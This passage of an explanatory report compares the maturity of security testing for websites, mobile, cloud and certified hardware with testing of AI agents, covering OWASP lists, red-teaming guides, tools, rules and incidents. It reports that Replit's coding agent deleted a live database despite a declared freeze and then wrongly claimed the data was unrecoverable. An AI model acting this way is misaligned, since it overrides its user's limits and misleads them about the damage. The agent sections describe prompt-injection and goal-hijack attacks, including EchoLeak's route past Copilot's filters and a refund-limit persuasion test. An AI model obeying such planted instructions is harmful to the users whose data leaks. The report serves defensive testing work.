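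Only nine of the 32 testing staff, from seven firms, said their reports included a proof of concept, such as a command the client could run to see the flaw. OWASP's guide asks for enough detail to replicate every finding. Most firms offered a retest instead, usually for an extra fee. One interviewee called leaving out the proof a "business decision". Clients who can't repeat the steps have to pay someone to check their fix.

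Clients also wanted to know the underlying causes of the flaws in their systems, but only seven of the testing staff said their reports covered any. Testers complained that clients fixed only the instance in the report, and that similar problems reappeared at the next yearly test.

Interviewees strongly opposed a standard that would tell testers how to test. Knowles and colleagues therefore proposed standards for what happens before and after the test. In a report for BSI on the same interviews, *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, they list three:

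- **Terminology:** agreed definitions of the different services, so that buyers know what they are paying for.
- **Reporting:** guidelines on structure and content, including root causes and an account of how the attack unfolded.
- **Audit:** guidance on using test results as evidence when an auditor examines an organisation's wider security management.

Eighteen of the testing staff and five clients supported common terminology. Shared terms would help buyers compare quotes but would not stop a public body from keeping its weakest server out of the test. Clients called for better guidance on scope, but the researchers did not propose a standard for it.

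### What the schemes improved

The same interviewees gave the British schemes much credit. Some recalled that five or ten years earlier, testers had often launched many exploits at once, without matching them to the target's software or fully knowing what they contained. By the time of the interviews, firms generally used only exploits they trusted and asked the client first. Many firms had also adopted general standards for quality and information security because they wanted CHECK or CREST approval. A testing firm's information security matters to its clients because its files describe how to break into their systems.

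CESG, the government body that ran CHECK, also reviewed reports and asked each firm for two examples of its best work every year. CREST handled complaints but did not audit reports, although two people from one of its member firms thought it should.

Eighteen of the testing staff worked for CREST members and ten for CHECK firms, so many of them were praising schemes that helped them win business. But they also harshly criticized other firms' reports, which makes their praise more believable. The schemes probably made testers more competent and careful. Whether clients became safer also depended on what they let the testers examine and what they fixed afterwards.

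### Eleven scanners, one website

In *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, Doupé, Cova and Vigna (2010) tested how much results differ when the target stays the same, which interviews can't show. They built a photo-sharing site called WackoPicko, planted 16 flaws in it and ran 11 scanners against it. The scanners ranged in price from free to more than $30,000. Before each run, the researchers restored the server to the same state, so that any differences came from the scanners and their settings.

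Each scanner ran three times. In the first run it received only the site's address, and in the second it also received a login. In the third, a person first browsed the site through the scanner to show it the vulnerable pages.

All 11 scanners eventually found a SQL injection flaw in the login form. Six needed only the site's address, four also needed a login, and one had to be shown the page. They all missed a second one. The site saved a new customer's first name and later pasted it into a query on another page, so to find the flaw, a scanner had to create an account with a malicious name and then visit that page.

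Eight of the 16 flaws went undetected by every scanner. One of the eight closely resembled the invoice flaw. Only three scanners tried changing the number in the page's address, and only one of those tried a number that worked, but it did not identify the result as a flaw. None of the scanners detected that a customer could apply the same discount coupon repeatedly until the order was free. A group of students with average security skills found all but one of the flaws.

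The number of false alarms also varied, from none for one scanner to more than 200 in every run for another. Some free or cheap scanners did as well as ones that cost thousands of dollars. These tools are now old and were tested on one artificial site, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's scanners. But the payment card standard already required scans at the time, and a shop could comply by using a tool that missed half of the flaws on its site.

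### People and methods differ too

Thirty paid web developers reviewed the code of a small web application in 2013. It had seven known flaws, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. They were not professional testers, but many companies rely on such reviews.

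Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four methods on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code:

- manual testing from written test cases, based on OWASP's verification standard;
- manual testing without a script, in which testers followed their own knowledge and hunches;
- automated tools that attack the running application;
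- automated tools that search the source code for suspicious patterns.

The source code tools found the most flaws, and unscripted manual testing found more severe ones. Each method found flaws that the other three missed, so a client who commissions only one kind of test will probably miss some, however well the testers do it.

In a study by Elder and colleagues, manual testing found about as many flaws per hour as the automated tools, or more. The earlier research they set out to replicate had found the automated tools faster, on systems of under 500,000 lines. Both results come from very few systems, so they don't establish which method is more efficient in general. Four graduate students put a combined eleven months of full-time work and twenty months of part-time work into the comparison, and the researchers also used assignments from a large university course. The amount of labor required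 may help explain why such studies are rare.

In the older fields, two good testers could thus examine the same website and find different flaws, though once one of them had written up a flaw properly, the other could reproduce it. WackoPicko started each run in the same state, so nondeterminism doesn't explain the difference. Disagreement between two tests is therefore not unique to AI agents.

### Can one number describe security?

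The OSSTMM promises more consistency than this. Version 3, published in 2010, says it can measure security accurately and express it as a single score, the "rav". The tester counts the openings in a system, adds credit for its protections and subtracts for its flaws. A server with three open network ports, for example, starts with three openings. A score of 100 means a perfect balance, and a product can carry a seal with its score so that buyers can compare products.

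Albrecht and Jensen (2020), in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, argue that no such scale exists, because security depends on what people are protecting and from whom. They compare someone who uses a menstruation app to avoid pregnancy, on a phone their partner can open, with a server patched four days ago, and say it makes no sense to ask which is more secure. The manual deliberately excludes risk from its score because risk varies with the threats and the surroundings, but Albrecht and Jensen argue that a tester needs to understand those threats and surroundings.

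They also find technical mistakes. The manual suggests that a file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show whether anyone has changed the file in transit. But an attacker who changes the file can also compute a new hash. They object that the manual's chapter on people treats employees as threats, and quote its instruction to test what it would take "to incite fear, revolt, violence, and chaos". They conclude that security professionals should abandon the manual.

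Albrecht and Jensen critiqued the manual's text but did not examine whether testers who used it found fewer flaws, and the firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed combined the manual with other methods anyway. A meaningless score may do little harm if the tester also reports the flaws behind it, but it could do more harm to a buyer who sees only the seal.

Albrecht and Jensen's more general point applies to every written method. A fixed list of steps helps when targets resemble one another, as many websites do, but a tester who follows it may overlook what is unusual about a particular target. If the list leaves out IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, a tester who follows only the list will miss attacks that arrive over IPv6.

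Even scoring a single flaw is difficult. Many clients required scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but testers told Knowles and colleagues that the version then in use ignored chains of flaws. Firms often used their own scores instead, which made it hard for clients to compare suppliers or track their own progress from year to year.

### Certified products that failed

A certificate reduces the result of an examination even further, to a pass. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces the certification of banking equipment back to a 1970 report by a US Defense Department task force chaired by Willis Ware. Ware wanted experts to inspect a computer on behalf of the authority responsible for its security. Under two later schemes, the international Common Criteria and the American FIPS-140, the manufacturer chooses and pays the commercial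 laboratory that does the evaluation.

Manufacturers that choose and pay their own laboratory, as CardSystems chose and paid its auditor, have a reason to pick one that asks few questions. As a safeguard, a government body issues the certificate and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

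If buyers can't tell a strict examination from an easy one, the makers of weak products have the most to gain from the easy one. A certificate may then attract the products it should exclude, which economists call adverse selection. The laboratories' complaints suggest that something like this was happening, but they don't show how many bad products were certified.

The Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers enter their card's PIN, was one that did. It had a compartment in the back with enough room to hide a listening device. A criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs.

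The terminal was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked for the laboratory's name and its report, both of which should have been public, but got neither. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal without involving the government body that issues certificates. APACS, the British banking association that ran this arrangement, called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a difference that shopkeepers could hardly be expected to notice.

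The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, failed in another way. Its hardware had sensors to detect drilling, unusual temperatures and X-rays, and it passed at the highest level of FIPS-140. But the evaluation left out the software that decided what users could do with the keys.

That software allowed a strong key to leave the device only if another strong key encrypted it. A strong key consisted of two 56-bit halves. The attack, which Bond published in 2001, exploited this structure:

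1. Have the device generate two weak keys of 56 bits each.
2. Find both by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them as the two halves of a new key, which the device accepts as strong.
4. Export the bank's secret keys encrypted under the new key, and decrypt them.

The attacker never had to touch the certified hardware. The Heartland breach also began outside the part of the network that mattered most to the assessors. In 1970, Ware warned about combining certified and uncertified parts and recommended examining each system again where it was installed, but Common Criteria and FIPS-140 certify only the design.

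This also hurt bank customers. When they disputed a payment, banks sometimes cited the certificates as evidence that their systems could not be at fault, often without disclosing the reports. The customers had not chosen the equipment and could not ask an expert to look for gaps in the evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues want certification reports to be public and products to be recertified when criminals learn new techniques.

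They had found many of these failures themselves and chose them to illustrate an argument, so their article cannot show how often certification fails. The problem also occurs outside banking. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist on a security rating that the US National Security Agency once gave to computer systems: "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Participants suggested also looking at the Federal Aviation Administration, which had long certified software, to learn what had worked.

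### Has SQL injection become rarer?

SQL injection should be one of the easiest flaws for testing to reduce. It has been public since 1998, is simple to test for, can be fixed reliably, and has been on the payment card industry's list since 2004. But measuring its decline would require running the same tests on comparable applications over two decades, and the available figures are much rougher than that.

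OWASP's Top 10 at least covers most of the period. The edition that Doupé and colleagues used for their 2010 study ranked cross-site scripting first, SQL injection second and broken access control tenth. By 2025 broken access control was first, and cross-site scripting and SQL injection were both part of the injection category, which ranked fifth.

That may be progress, or it may only mean that other problems have grown, because the list ranks problems against each other. OWASP has also changed how it compiles the list, and part of the rise of broken access control comes from merging several older categories into it.

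Elder and colleagues note that cross-site scripting entries in the US National Vulnerability Database have increased faster than entries for other types of flaw, such as code injection. But counts of published flaws also rise when there is more software or when more people look for flaws, so they can't show how likely a given website is to have one.

If SQL injection really has become rarer, testers may have found the flaws and prompted developers to fix them. Or developers may have stopped writing them because many web frameworks, the ready-made code on which they build sites, now send parameterised queries by default. That protects a site even if its developer has never heard of SQL injection.

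The rankings fit both explanations, since under either one we would expect injection to fall and broken access control to rise. Scanners were fairly good at finding simple SQL injection but nearly useless for flaws like the one in the invoice page. Frameworks have the same gap, because they can separate a command from a customer's text but have no information about which customer may open which invoice.

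Comparing applications at their first test could help separate the effect of frameworks from the effect of testing. If frameworks caused most of the improvement, new applications should contain fewer injection flaws before anyone tests them, whereas improvement due mostly to testing should appear in older applications between one test and the next.

The safer defaults probably deserve more of the credit. Testers interviewed by Knowles and colleagues said that clients often fixed only the instance named in the report. Such a client would fix one search box, while a framework that sends user input as parameters by default also protects search boxes its users have yet to write. Testing may still have helped indirectly, because framework developers had more reason to change their defaults once people kept finding and exploiting the flaw.

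Secure defaults help only if developers keep them, and many Android developers weakened them. Web developers can also bypass a framework's protection by pasting user input into the text of a database query, and a tester can still check for that by entering an apostrophe.

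## What exists for testing AI agents, and did it come faster?

Since the start of 2025, OWASP and other bodies have published lists of flaws, test procedures, a verification standard and free tools for testing AI agents. But no single character exposes a flaw in an agent the way an apostrophe exposes SQL injection. Few companies have to use any of the published material, and buyers can't easily tell which testers are good at attacking agents.

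### Two lists of flaws

OWASP published its first Top 10 security risks for applications built on large language models in 2023. The list covers chatbots and search assistants as well as agents. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition on 2 September 2026. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the other seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption of computing power, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in how models store and retrieve documents, and careless handling of a model's output.

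For this edition, OWASP compared practitioners' rankings with thousands of real incidents for the first time. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, said expert opinion and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk. Prompt injection stayed first despite a limited number of incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The experts may be overestimating it, or injections may be hard to recognise afterwards because a log may show only that an agent used a permitted tool. OWASP's web list has a similar mismatch over supply chain failures, which worried practitioners but rarely appeared in test results.

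OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers only AI agents, on 10 December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. The ten entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

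The recruiting agent that obeyed white text in a CV suffered an agent goal hijack (ASI01), in which an outsider's text replaces the task the user set. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example with email. An attacker sends an employee a message that contains a hidden instruction. When the employee later asks an assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant follows the instruction and sends earlier emails and attachments to the attacker, even though the employee never clicked on anything suspicious.

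Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) is about authority that reaches the wrong agent. In Sotiropoulos's example, a programmer's assistant holds a token, which works like a password, for managing a company's code on GitHub. The assistant passes part of a job to an agent with fewer powers, and the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then asks the weaker agent to make a private project public, and the agent, acting as a confused deputy, uses the token to do so. Developers can prevent this more reliably than a goal hijack by issuing tokens that work for only one workflow, as Sotiropoulos recommends.

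Two testers using a shared list should give the same weakness the same name, but with the agent list this is only partly true. If hidden text makes an agent delete files with a token it should not have had, a tester could file the flaw under ASI01, ASI02 or ASI03. The "Cascading failures" category describes how damage spreads, whatever started it, and an agent can go "rogue" without an attacker. The name of the first entry was unsettled at launch, when OWASP's press release called it "Agent Behavior Hijacking". The web categories also overlap, and OWASP has been merging and splitting them for two decades.

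### Two procedures, and one test in detail

In January 2025, OWASP (2025) published a guide to red teaming generative AI, which covers models and the applications around them. On 28 May, the Cloud Security Alliance published a procedure specifically for agents, the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), written with the OWASP AI Exchange. The agent guide gives testers requirements, steps to follow and example prompts for each kind of weakness.

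The guide has twelve categories, including attacks on an agent's permissions, its memory, its human supervisors and its communication with other agents. Huang (2025), the lead author, wrote it for experienced testers and deliberately left out conventional application testing, attacks on a model in isolation, and how to rank and repair flaws. By contrast, Britain's CHECK scheme requires a solution for every flaw in a report. Testers who follow the agent guide must find repairs elsewhere, and some flaws have no complete repair.

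OWASP's AI Testing Guide reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. Matteo Meucci, who organised the 2006 rewrite of the web Testing Guide, leads the project with Marco Morana. In a format familiar to web testers, each test has an identifier, such as AITG-APP-02 for indirect prompt injection, so that a report can cite exactly what the tester did. The guide has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data.

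Only some of these tests concern agents directly. One checks the limits on an agent's behaviour, and others check whether plugins stay within their boundaries and whether someone can misuse a system's capabilities. The guide also includes tests for bias, toxic output and over-reliance on AI, which a security tester would not normally examine. A buyer who asks for "an AI Testing Guide assessment" therefore still has to say which tests matter. Srivastava, whose employer sells such assessments, advises choosing tests based on what the system can do and which data it can reach.

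The Cloud Security Alliance describes one agent test, the "temporary role upgrade", in a later evaluation of a testing tool. The tester gives an agent extra powers, withdraws them, and checks whether the agent can still use them. Applied to an invented agent that handles refunds for the online shop, the test might go like this:

1. Confirm the normal limit. The agent may refund up to $50 by itself, so a customer's request for $200 should go to a manager.
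2. Have a manager raise the limit for one case, and confirm that the agent can now refund $200.
3. Withdraw the higher limit.
4. Ask for another $200 refund, first in the same conversation and then in a new one. Tell the agent that the manager's approval still applies.
5. Check the payment system to see whether any money moved.

If the money moved, the tester has to find out why. The payment system may have failed to withdraw the higher limit. That is ordinary broken access control, which will probably appear on every run and can be fixed permanently by a developer. Or the limit may exist only in the agent's instructions, and the customer persuaded the agent to ignore it. That attack may work on some runs and fail on others, and stricter wording may not stop it. It is more dependable to have the payment system enforce the limit, whatever the agent requests.

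As with the invoice test, only someone who knows the shop's rules can say which refunds are legitimate.

### Requirements for the machinery around the model

OWASP modelled its Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) on the ASVS, its standard for web applications. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents and one on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. The standard has three levels of assurance, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most systems in real use.

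Requirement C9.4.3, for instance, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can answer yes or no by checking the settings and the dates on the credentials, and a colleague checking the same records will get the same answer. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists other requirements for agents, including limits on how much work an agent may do, human approval for high-impact actions and a way to shut the agent down. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration tests and has an interest in the standard's success.

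Most of these requirements concern the conventional software around the model, so testers can check them much as they would check the requirements for a website. A requirement to screen tool output for hidden instructions is harder to test. Testers can easily confirm that a screen exists, but they can measure how well it works only against the attacks they try, and the next attacker may try something else. OWASP's companion wiki gives a way to verify each requirement and records where the tools are immature or the research is unfinished.

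OWASP also took over the Agent Control Standard from a donor in 2026. The standard covers enforcing limits on an agent while it runs, so it is a defence that testers may examine rather than a testing method.

### Tools that see the words but not the actions

Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) is free and open source. The tester supplies hostile prompts and chooses an attack strategy. PyRIT sends the prompts to the target, adapts later ones to the target's replies, and keeps a log. A scoring program then checks whether an attack worked. The scorer may itself be a language model, so it can make mistakes.

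The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined how well the toolkit suits testing agents, using GPT-4 and Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models as targets. PyRIT handled long hostile conversations well and could run automatically whenever developers changed their software. But it doesn't operate an agent's tools or check its permissions. The roles, memory and access rights in its tests are part of a fictional scenario described to the model. There was also no official library of attack patterns, so testers had to assemble their own.

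In the refund test, PyRIT could try hundreds of ways to persuade the agent in step 4, but it could not carry out step 5 without extra work by the tester. A test that checks only the conversation would misjudge an agent that writes "I've refunded your $200" after the payment system has refused the request, or one that apologises after the money has gone.

Promptfoo, another test framework, groups its checks by the entries in OWASP's agent list. A tester puts `owasp:agentic:asi01` in a settings file, and the framework tries attacks related to goal hijacking, including indirect prompt injection. This saves time, but a clean result shows only that those attacks failed. A vendor could easily use it to claim that its agent "passes ASI01", which would mean about as little as claiming to comply with the web Top 10.

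OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is designed to check whether a change to an agent's prompt, model or tools has brought back a weakness that developers thought they had removed. A team writes down a known attack and the outcome it expects, for example that no email leaves the company. The harness then repeats the attack after each change and records what the agent did. Much of this is still planned. OWASP lists the harness as an incubator project, its label for early work, and aims to build a small, usable core in the first year.

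Beginners can practise on FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable OWASP application, as web and mobile testers did on similar applications. Tools for testing agents are less convenient than sqlmap was for web testers in 2012, because someone first has to connect the test to the agent's real tools and decide which actions count as a breach.

### CREST accredits the tester's use of AI

OffSec, which runs the OSCP exam, and other training companies have begun to offer practical exams in attacking AI systems. Such exams matter more once large buyers ask for them, as the British government did with CHECK, but these are too new for that to have happened.

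On 28 July 2026 CREST, the industry body that accredits testing firms, launched a module called "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing". It assesses whether a firm uses AI responsibly in its own work, for instance when it tests an ordinary website, but does not certify tests of AI agents. Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that the module is an optional addition to CREST's existing accreditation. Clients can complain to CREST if an accredited firm breaks the rules, and CREST can discipline the firm.

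No firm had the accreditation at launch. By 3 September ten did, including ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and Thoropass, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026). CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, had wanted the first accreditations within a month because a longer wait would have made the launch less meaningful. A buyer with an agent to test could easily misread the certificate, which is not evidence that any of the ten firms can find a prompt injection, although some may be very good at it.

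CREST had reason to hurry because many security providers were already using AI. In a report it published in March 2026, 76% of providers said they had increased their use of AI over the past year, and 69% were using it in their daily services. A later survey covered 26 firms that carry out threat-led tests, which are red team exercises based on intelligence about real attackers. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of these firms used AI beyond experimentation, most often for reporting and assessment. The sample was small, and the firms were describing their own practice.

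Respondents were much more cautious about letting AI act. Of the eleven providers of regulated tests that answered the question about who may carry out an attack, none allowed AI to do so autonomously, though one commercial provider did. Of all respondents, 62% thought autonomous actions needed the client's explicit approval, and 92% thought the same about sending client information to an outside AI service. Testers who run agents may learn a good deal about how agents go wrong, but a firm can run them for years without attacking a client's agent.

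### Which rules demand an attack?

No general rule requires a company to have testers attack its agent before using it, though older rules can apply to agents indirectly. If the shop's refund agent can access card data, it is part of the environment that PCI DSS requires testers to attack every year. But PCI DSS has no separate test for prompt injection, so a tester could examine the servers thoroughly and never send the agent a hostile message.

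The newer rules and certificates differ mainly in whom they bind and whether they require an attack:

- **EU AI Act, powerful models:** providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial tests. The duty concerns the model. It does not require another company to test the agent it builds with that model.
- **EU AI Act, high-risk systems:** these include software that selects job applicants, so the recruiting agent would probably qualify. They must withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, but the Act prescribes no penetration test. The EU has postponed these duties, the first of them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
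- **ETSI:** the European standards body has published baseline security requirements for AI that build on a British code of practice. Sotiropoulos wrote the guide to implementing that code. The baseline calls for security testing before a system goes into use and leaves the method open. Companies can choose whether to adopt it.
- **NIST:** its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It asks organisations to evaluate the security of their AI systems, without laying down a particular attack test.
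- **AIUC-1:** this private certificate for AI agents requires regular adversarial tests by outsiders. A company needs it only if a customer or insurer asks for it.

The strictest requirement for testing agents comes from AIUC-1, a voluntary certificate, while the compulsory adversarial test applies to models. Mobile has a similar gap, since every app must pass the store's review but few developers pay for an independent assessment. AIUC-1 could become compulsory in practice if large customers refused to buy agents without it, just as shops had to accept the card companies' terms.

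### How long did each field take?

The next table compares the dates. The figures in brackets are approximate years since people began using the technology on a large scale.

| Field and starting point | First list | First procedure | Verification standard | Rule requiring tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, from 1995 | 2003 (8) | 2004 (9) | 2008 (13) | 2004 (9) |
| Mobile, from July 2008 | 2011 (3) | 2018 (10) | 2018 (10) | No general rule |
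| Cloud, from March 2006 | 2009 (3) | 2015 (9) | 2016 (10) | 2011 (6) |
| Agents, from November 2022 | 2025 (3) | 2025 (2.5) | By late 2026 (at most 4) | No general rule |
| Agents, from January 2025 | 2025 (under 1) | 2025 (under 1) | By late 2026 (at most 2) | No general rule |

Several of these entries are judgement calls. The web has no official date for opening to business, so the table uses the year Amazon and eBay opened. It counts the Cloud Security Alliance's guidance as the first cloud list, although that guidance was organised more by areas of concern than by flaws, and it counts the first CIS benchmark for AWS as the cloud verification standard. The rules bind only businesses that take cards and cloud providers that sell to US agencies. The table leaves out OWASP's unfinished draft, which would have given mobile a procedure by 2016.

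The comparison of speed depends most on the starting date chosen for agents. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought language models to a mass public, but ChatGPT was then a chatbot that could not send an email or issue a refund. OWASP's Steve Wilson says agents moved from experiments to real deployments in 2025. Counting from January of that year makes the list and the procedure look almost immediate, but it ignores people who had been experimenting with agents since 2023.

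Counting from ChatGPT, the agent list took three years, which is no faster than mobile or cloud. Counting to OWASP's first report on agent threats, published in February 2025, would shorten that by only ten months. The procedure came much sooner, in two and a half years at most, compared with nine or ten in each of the older fields. The verification standard also came early from either starting date. Agents still have no general rule requiring tests, but that is not yet late by the older fields' standards, since such a rule took six years for cloud and nine for the web.

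Agents have a smaller lead when the count starts from the discovery of the flaw that worried testers most in each field. *Phrack* described SQL injection in December 1998, and OWASP's web Testing Guide appeared six years later. Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, and the Cloud Security Alliance's agent guide appeared two years and eight months later. That puts agents a little over three years ahead in procedures, compared with more than six by the first measure. Almost four of the web's nine years by that first measure had passed before anyone publicly described SQL injection.

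### The organisations were already there

OWASP did not exist when *Phrack* published its article on SQL injection. Its founders had to attract volunteers and work out what a useful list or test should look like. Agent testers could start with all of that in place. For agents, OWASP reused the formats of its ten-entry list, numbered tests and three-level verification standard. The Cloud Security Alliance already had working groups, and CREST could add a module to an accreditation that firms already held.

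Some of the same people were involved too. Meucci worked on both testing guides, and Jim Manico, a long-standing OWASP contributor, founded the AISVS. The review board for the agent list included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, so public bodies were reading drafts long before they had to decide whether to require anything. Tal Skverer of Astrix Security called the agent list a "remarkably quick turnaround" and noted that agents in real use were still at an early stage.

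This explains much of the speed, but an experienced organisation can produce a well-designed document before anyone knows whether its tests work. OWASP wrote its web guide after testers had spent several years trying the same techniques on many sites and seeing which ones found flaws. The agent procedures drew on far less experience and were written while agents were still changing, so they may need heavier revision than the web guide did.

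Borrowed formats can also carry over assumptions. A test with an identifier and a pass or fail column suggests that the tester runs it once and records the result. Srivastava advises retesting by repeating the original attack and then trying related ones, which is sensible by web standards. But if an agent fails only on some runs, repeating the attack once may miss a weakness that is still there.

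### Publication is not adoption

OWASP reports that people downloaded the 2026 list for language models more than 10,000 times within 48 hours, and that its AI security project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These numbers show that many people are interested, but not how many have tested anything, since people can download the list or join the project without doing any testing. OWASP says its AI Testing Guide has 24 contributors, and still classes it as an incubator project.

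Sotiropoulos and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. They say that Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's agent documents in their own publications, and that AWS and Microsoft products refer to or include OWASP's list of threats. These companies' choices affect many developers. But the claims come from the project's leaders, and a company can cite a list of threats without running the tests.

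Web security shows that a testing method can be published many years before it is widely used. About 12 years after OWASP's Testing Guide first appeared, few of the testers Knowles and colleagues interviewed named it. The payment card standard required penetration tests for nearly a decade before it called for an accepted method.

Contracts that name a testing procedure would be better signs of adoption for agents, as would reports that cite individual tests, such as AITG-APP-02, with the version and the number of runs. Buyers could ask for both now, without waiting for a regulator to require them.

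## Which incidents are driving the testing of agents?

AI agents have now had enough incidents to compare with the card breaches and Capital One. Three from 2025 had very different causes, and the one that affected the most companies didn't involve tricking a model. In 2026, the most serious cases came from security tests that strayed into real companies' systems.

### EchoLeak: a serious flaw with no known victims

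Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to make Copilot leak those emails and files, and privately told Microsoft.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot that are worded as if for a human reader. The employee later asks Copilot about something else. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then tries to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything, and its request carries the details to the attacker.

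The attack had to get past a filter for prompt injections, a filter for outside links, and a list of sites approved for loading images. It got past the list by using an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. This is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw as the one in Capital One's firewall, and a web tester would recognise it without knowing anything about language models.

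Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page says that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including chat history and retrieved files. Aim reported a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. But Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer, so the only known attack is the researchers' demonstration. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

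Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes strip some links and images from outside content. Customers can also stop Copilot from reading outside emails, which makes it safer but less useful. OWASP's list for agents cites EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack (ASI01).

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

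Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from a user's description. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. No attacker was involved. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

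Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then said the data could not be recovered, but that Lemkin restored it by hand. The agent also said it had "panicked". A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Replit's setup explains more. It used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on a draft could delete real records. The freeze was only text in a conversation, with no technical control to enforce it. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases, easier recovery and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr thought separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but it still saw no way to enforce a freeze.

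OWASP cites the case as an example of a "rogue agent" (ASI10), although it would also fit under tool misuse. The label affects how a tester would look for the problem. A tester looking for rogue behaviour might run the agent for days and see none, while one checking permissions could have found in minutes that the agent was able to delete live data.

### Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, uses tokens to connect it to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. An intruder spent months exploring Salesloft's and Drift's systems, got into Drift's AWS environment and stole the tokens, according to The Record.

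From 8 to 18 August 2025, the intruder used them to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to other systems. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that more than 700 organisations might be affected. One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), said the intruder had reached its support records, some of which could contain customers' access tokens.

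Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention a theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google made the theft public on 26 August, and two days later it warned that tokens for every other system connected to Drift might be compromised too.

A tester could have sent the chatbot hostile prompts for a month without finding the weakness, because the intruder never needed to deceive the chatbot. The remedies are conventional, such as storing tokens safely and limiting what each token can do. In their launch post for OWASP's agent list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention leaked credentials under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) but don't name Drift.

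Criminals can also use agents to carry out attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations the company disrupted up to August 2026. Such attacks are a reason to measure how well a model can hack, which is separate from whether an outsider can hijack a shop's refund agent. Developers measure hacking ability before they release a model, and in 2026 those tests also caused incidents.

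### Tests that reached real companies

In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The developer switches off the filters that would block such work for ordinary customers, to find out the most the model can do.

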